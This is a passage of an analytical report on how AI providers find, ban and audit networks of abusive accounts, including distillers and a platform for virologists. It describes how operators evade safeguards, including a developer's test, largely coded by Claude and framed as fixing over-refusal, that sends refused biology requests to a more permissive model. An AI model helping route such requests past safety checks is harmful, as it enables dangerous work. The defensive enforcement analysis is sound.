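Vetting has weaknesses too, because vetted logins are worth stealing and a genuine scientist at a respected institution can still do dangerous work. Institutional checks would have confirmed that many of the people in Anthropic's biology cases were real researchers, but Anthropic would still have had to decide whether to help a civilian scientist whose experiments would take place at a military institute. A provider also needs to keep monitoring vetted users, who must therefore let it retain records of their unpublished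 research.

Large universities and companies can handle the paperwork more easily than a student, a small laboratory or an independent security researcher. To reduce this disadvantage, a provider could let universities vouch for their members and established researchers sponsor people without an institution. It could also define the restricted field narrowly, so that a biology student who wants an explanation of how vaccines work doesn't have to apply.

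## Shutting down a network and checking that it stays down

When a provider suspects that one operator controls a few hundred accounts, it can block their harmful requests, ask their owners for identity documents, or ban them. Banning an innocent customer by mistake can put them out of business, whereas blocking one of their requests only denies them an answer.

### How much evidence to require

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that banning an operator's account does one unit of good and banning an innocent customer does c units of harm. If p is the probability that an account belongs to the operator, a ban does more good than harm on average when p is above c / (1 + c). If a wrongful ban does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the provider should be at least 95% sure before banning. The threshold is only 50% for an identity check that does as much harm to an innocent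 customer as good against an operator, and 20% for blocking a single request if a wrongful block does a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good.

The value of c depends on the customer. Losing a free account opened yesterday is a nuisance, but losing an API account can shut down a company whose product depends on it. Correct bans also differ in how much harm they prevent, so a provider can reasonably act on weaker evidence when it suspects weapons work than when it suspects spam.

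The probability has to apply to each account. An investigator might be 99% sure that a cluster contains an operator but only 60% sure that an account at its edge belongs to that operator. The provider could then ban the core of the cluster and ask the holders of the other accounts for identification.

Operators notice blocks quickly. The September 2026 advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies*, from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. A block still stops the request, which may be all that matters if the request is dangerous. In distillation, though, each answer is worth very little, so a block mostly prompts the operator to move to another route.

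The advisory therefore recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. This gives the operator less warning, though the agencies also report that the Chinese companies test answers for such countermeasures. It is also a bad way to treat someone who may be innocent. An engineer who receives subtly worse answers may build something with them, and won't know to appeal as a banned customer would. It is safer to withhold material that only a distiller is likely to miss. For example, Anthropic now has Claude summarise its internal reasoning, which makes transcripts less useful for training and doesn't require the company to identify distillers first.

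### Banning at once or watching first

A provider rarely knows the whole network when it finds the first part. If it bans the accounts it has found, the operator can compare them with the accounts that remain and work out how the provider detected them. If the provider waits, it can map more of the network, but the misuse continues.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 accounts, each sending 1,000 requests a day. The provider has found 600 of them and could find 950 by watching for another ten days. The table shows how many requests each choice would prevent over 30 days.

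| Operator's ability to rebuild | Ban 600 accounts now | Watch for ten days, then ban 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 200 accounts a day until it has 1,000 again | 1.2 million | 2.75 million |
| Can't replace accounts | 18 million | 19 million |

Waiting to ban an operator who rebuilds quickly does little harm, because an early ban would have caused only three days of disruption. If the operator can't replace accounts, waiting becomes worthwhile only after 27 days. Even against the fast rebuilder, the later ban prevents just 9% of the operator's 30 million requests. The provider gains far more if monitoring the accounts reveals a feature that lets it recognise replacements on their first day.

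These totals count every request as equally harmful, which is roughly true of distillation but not of intrusions or weapons work, where one answer may cause most of the harm. In the 2025 espionage case, the operators were breaking into real organisations, and Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them.

In distillation cases, Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind relay traffic before acting, instead of banning relay accounts one at a time. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so it could follow the work from data collection to launch. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This showed Anthropic how fast a distiller adapts, but it also meant that MiniMax got answers from a newer model.

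While it watches a network, the provider can still block dangerous requests, stop the accounts' limits from rising and warn likely victims. It should decide in advance when to stop watching, for example after seven days or when a request names a target. Investigators will usually want a few more days, so someone outside the investigation should have to approve any extension.

The provider should ban all the accounts in a network at the same time. If it bans twenty accounts that share a payment card on Monday and the others on Friday, the operator learns not to share cards between accounts.

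### Where operators went after bans

Displacement is an operator's move to new accounts, another model or another provider after a ban. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly shifted to a second pool. Accounts in these pools also carried other companies' requests, so Alibaba may simply have used more of a relay's existing capacity. A provider that watched only the banned accounts would have seen their traffic fall to zero and concluded that the ban had worked. It could have measured the remaining traffic by counting how often Alibaba's fixed prompt still appeared anywhere on the service.

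The operator of the platform for virologists was also hard to remove. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through other companies.

Anthropic learned more about the platform by watching the operator return. The developer had written a test to check that a biology request Claude would normally refuse went to a more permissive model instead. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developer presented as a fix for excessive refusals. A ban by Anthropic could not affect the requests that the platform sent elsewhere.

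Zhipu's staff switched to less guarded models because of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, even though they had not been banned. A provider that protects only its newest model should expect this. It can extend the safeguards to its older models or retire those models, but either step affects honest customers who have built products on them.

Publicly naming the distillers didn't stop them either. In September, Anthropic attributed far more exchanges to DeepSeek and Moonshot than it had when it first named them in February. Some of the increase may come from better detection and some from the newer practice of forwarding customers' requests, but both companies clearly still had access.

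All these operators are large or unusually motivated, and Anthropic could describe their return only because it recognised them. A provider can't distinguish an operator who gave up from one who moved to a downloadable model or came back well disguised. The cases are therefore good evidence that bans often fail against determined operators, but they are almost no help in estimating how often bans work against a fraudster with three accounts and little money.

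A provider could test how well bans work by experimenting on low-harm abuse. For instance, it could immediately ban a random half of the networks it detects abusing free trials, ban the other half a week later, and compare how much similar traffic remains. Without such a comparison, it can't tell whether a network shrank because of the ban or because the operator had finished.

### What companies share, and through whom

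The main industry channel for sharing information is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as suspected attackers, and dangerous capabilities (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). The Future of Life Institute (2025), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that the details of how members were using the agreement were unclear.

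Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. It doesn't give the number of accounts or campaigns found as a result. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that, as of August, the members still didn't include SpaceX's AI business or any start-up.

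To counter distillation, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashes let two companies discover that they have received the same text without revealing it to each other. This would work well for the fixed prompt in Alibaba's requests, but changing one character produces a different hash. Network addresses can also become outdated if an operator stops using a proxy in someone's home, because the address may soon belong to an innocent household. Each shared indicator therefore needs a date and an expiry.

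Companies can fill some of the gaps by contacting each other directly. After investigating the dating-app network, Anthropic told the other AI companies which of their models the studio was using, gave Apple and Google details of how the apps got through store review, and published some of the studio's domains and network addresses. The studio had varied the code of more than 20 apps to get past the stores' similarity checks, so these details could help the stores connect apps that looked unrelated.

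The US government's channels for sharing information with companies have multiplied in 2026, but most serve purposes other than shutting down networks of accounts. In April, according to Security Management, the White House planned to tell AI companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a July initiative for AI developers and essential services to share information about software vulnerabilities. In November, the White House's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The task force does not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task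 force*, reports experts' concern that this could hamper work with these industries.

The September advisory comes closest to what a provider needs. It recommends comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and the services that route requests to several models. It also suggests signs to look for, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. But a company that finds an ordinary fraud network will probably still have to call its counterparts directly.

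The Forum's updates and the companies' threat reports show that sharing helps investigators begin or confirm a case. WhatsApp's lead started OpenAI's investigation of the Cambodian scam group, and other companies' observations supported some of Anthropic's attributions in February. The updates and reports don't show that sharing has shortened any campaign. To measure the effect on duration, a recipient could record whether it already knew about each indicator, how many new accounts the indicator revealed, and how long those accounts had been active.

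In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director advises Congress to put the usefulness of shared signals ahead of their volume. Each indicator a company receives can generate flags for reviewers who may already be behind. If one provider wrongly bans a customer, sharing the evidence may also lead several others to ban that customer. Recipients should therefore treat an indicator as a reason to investigate, and a company that reverses a ban should notify everyone who received the evidence.

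### Legal limits on cooperation

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Just Security argues that much sharing of security information is probably already legal, but that the uncertainty makes company lawyers cautious. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in late 2024, and by August 2026 they had issued no guidelines for AI security. Meserole testified that Forum members had been careful even in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

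This can be true even though The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* relays a Bloomberg report that the three companies share information through the Forum. The companies can tell each other what a campaign looks like and still decide separately what to do about it.

In July 2026, two U.S. senators introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would protect companies that share information in good faith about certain AI security risks. The companies would have to prove that security was essentially their only purpose, and recipients would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information. For example, a security team couldn't pass a competitor's customer details to its own company's sales staff.

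Even if it passed, the bill would leave gaps. The risks it covers include distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that threatens national security, help with mass-casualty or cyber weapons, and serious disruption of infrastructure. The dating-app fraud doesn't obviously fit any of them. The protection for sharing also excludes boycotts, so an agreement among all providers to refuse a certain operator could still be risky. It would be safer for each company to receive the indicators and decide for itself.

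The Just Security article comes from an institute that advised the bill's sponsors and so has an interest in the outcome. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough. The bill also covers agreements to delay AI models, which are more controversial than its provisions on sharing. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration criticized a broad exemption that would let companies slow development together. Opposition to coordinated delays could hold up the sharing provisions.

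A 2015 law already protects companies that share information about conventional cyber threats. That information might include the network addresses used in an AI-assisted intrusion. The law was close to expiring by mid-November 2026.

### When the provider bans the wrong people

Automated enforcement can ban accounts by mistake. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes an English-teaching business that had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta accused it of fraud and deception. The owners appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal, said it would permanently delete their information and allowed no further review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

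Meta says that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says that the five bans the New York Times asked about were made by older tools, so those cases are weak evidence against the newest system. But if the 13% refers to mistakes per decision, the total number of mistakes would still rise if the number of decisions grew by more than 15%. The figure also doesn't show whether the appeals process corrects the remaining mistakes.

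In another case, hackers took over the accounts of a Juneteenth celebration group, and Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child abuse material. The organiser sent identity documents and complained to a federal regulator, but made no progress until the Times intervened. An AI provider faces the same situation when a thief uses a customer's API key. It should cancel the key and help the customer secure the account, because a ban would punish the victim and barely inconvenience the thief.

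Banning whole clusters adds a risk, because one wrong link can get many innocent people banned. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 accounts share many links, and one card payment connects them to another 100. If there is a 20% chance that the payment came from a stolen card, the expected number of wrongful bans is 20, but the actual number will be either 0 or 100. Accounts connected through longer chains of links are less likely to belong to the cluster. If each link has an independent 95% chance of being right, an account five links from the core has only a 77% chance of belonging with it.

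Before a mass ban, the provider can remove each link in turn and see which accounts drop out of the cluster. Those accounts need separate evidence. The provider can also suspend the cluster without deleting its data, so that it can undo a mistake completely.

Appeals can fail to reveal this kind of error. At the 3.5% appeal rate that Anthropic's figures imply, only three or four of the 100 people in the example would appeal, even if all were innocent. A reviewer who considered each appeal separately and saw the same card payment each time might reject them all. When one appeal casts doubt on a link, the provider should recheck everyone it banned because of that link, including those who didn't appeal.

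Automation is reasonable for simple appeals, such as those where a customer only has to prove that they live in a supported country. It is much less suitable when the appeal system relies on the same evidence or model as the original ban. A person with the authority to restore access should decide appeals that dispute how accounts were grouped or that affect someone's livelihood. The ban notice should state the kind of rule the customer allegedly broke and whether the decision depended on links to other accounts. It can leave out the specific links, since revealing them would help operators avoid them.

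### Measuring whether enforcement works

The number of bans is a poor measure of success, since a provider can raise it by banning innocent people or by letting operators return more often and banning them again. Five other measures, used together, are more useful.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days until return | Days from a ban to the same operator's next request from any account | Unrecognised returns look like success |
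| Cost per completed task | Everything the operator spends, divided by the tasks it completes | The provider has to estimate both |
| Share of a planted network found | Planted accounts correctly linked to their network, divided by all planted accounts in it | Testers may be easier to catch than criminals |
| Time to the first correct flag | Time from a network's first harmful request to the first flag that identifies the misuse | Leaving out missed networks makes detection look faster |
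| Wrongful bans per thousand | Innocent accounts among every 1,000 banned, estimated from a random sample | Successful appeals miss people who don't appeal |

Suppose a provider bans ten networks and sees six return, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 20 days, but hasn't seen the other four after 90 days. The six took about seven days to return on average, but this figure leaves out the four that either stayed down or returned undetected. The median for all ten is 14.5 days, and the provider should report it along with the number still missing. A better detector may recognise more returns and so lower the median, which would make the bans look less effective.

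A brief ban may not matter to a rich operator because it barely raises the cost per task. In the earlier illustration, an operator paid $21,000 a day for a million answers, or 2.1 cents each. A ban that stops all work for three days and requires 1,000 new accounts at $5 each raises the average cost over a month to only about 2.12 cents. A countermeasure that made 30% of the answers useless for training would raise the cost of a useful answer to 3 cents. Bans do more damage to an operator with a deadline, because three lost days may matter more than the money.

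The provider should measure the time to the first correct flag from the first harmful request, even if the investigation began much later. It also needs to record whether the flag came before the harm was done, as the harm-window test did for single conversations.

The rate of wrongful bans can be hard to estimate from published appeals. Anthropic reversed 42,000 of 11.4 million bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, or 3.7 per thousand. If everyone had appealed and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, it would have reversed about 105 per thousand. The true rate is probably between the two, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. A provider can narrow this range by having independent reviewers examine 1,000 randomly chosen bans, which would take 167 hours at ten minutes each. If they found 20 mistakes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12 to 31 per thousand.

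### A test with planted accounts

A provider can learn what it misses by planting test networks of accounts and checking whether its staff find them. The numbers here are again illustrative.

1. A small team, separate from the investigators, sets up 40 networks of 20 accounts. Ten share payment details, ten share devices or connections, ten share only timing and content, and ten have no deliberate link.
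2. Each network works on a harmless task that the provider treats as forbidden for the test. Brown and colleagues used security-competition puzzles in this way.
3. The team also creates 40 innocent groups, such as a simulated class or start-up, whose members share links for ordinary reasons.
4. The accounts send requests at different speeds for several weeks, mixed with ordinary work. Reviewers and investigators don't know which accounts are planted.
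5. The provider bans the networks it finds. The testers then return with new accounts, using what they learned from the ban.
6. The team compares every flag, link and ban with a sealed list of the planted accounts.

A planted account may share an address with real customers, so the test needs a safeguard against banning them. Someone holding the sealed list should check each planned ban and cancel it if the customer's only connection to the cluster is through a planted account. After the test, the provider should delete these connections from its account graph. Buying some accounts from black-market merchants would make the test more realistic, but it would also fund the merchants.

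The provider should count networks as well as accounts, because the accounts within a network aren't independent. If it finds 28 of the 40 networks, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53 to 83%. If it finds seven of the ten networks of a single type, the interval is 35 to 93%. The provider would need more networks or repeated tests to know which links it handles worst. It should expect to find few of the networks without deliberate links, and finding many of them might mean the testers were careless.

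Planted returns also help the provider estimate how many banned networks have come back unnoticed. Suppose it recognises 60% of the planted networks when they return. If it bans ten real networks and sees six return, the best estimate is that 6 / 0.6 = 10 returned, so the four that seemed to have given up may all be active. If real operators hide better than the testers, the provider recognises fewer than 60% of their returning networks, and not seeing a network return is even weaker evidence that the ban deterred its operators.

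### What an outside auditor needs

Before the test begins, an auditor needs the sealed list and the definition of each measure, so that the provider can't drop an embarrassing network or change what counts as a detection. Afterwards, the auditor needs the complete log of flags, links, reviewers' decisions and bans, with times, including cases that the provider closed unread. A list of successful investigations alone wouldn't let the auditor calculate what share of networks the provider found.

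The auditor should draw random samples of real accounts, including both accounts the provider banned and some it never flagged. To judge whether a ban was wrong, the auditor has to see the evidence the reviewer saw, the appeal and any later correction. This may require reading private conversations, so it should happen on the provider's systems, with names removed where possible and a record of every file opened. Where customers have zero data retention, the auditor can check account links and enforcement records but can't confirm what the requests contained.

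The auditor should also be able to interview reviewers without their managers present. If the logs record that a reviewer approved 5,000 bans in an afternoon, the auditor can ask whether anyone expected that reviewer to read the cases.
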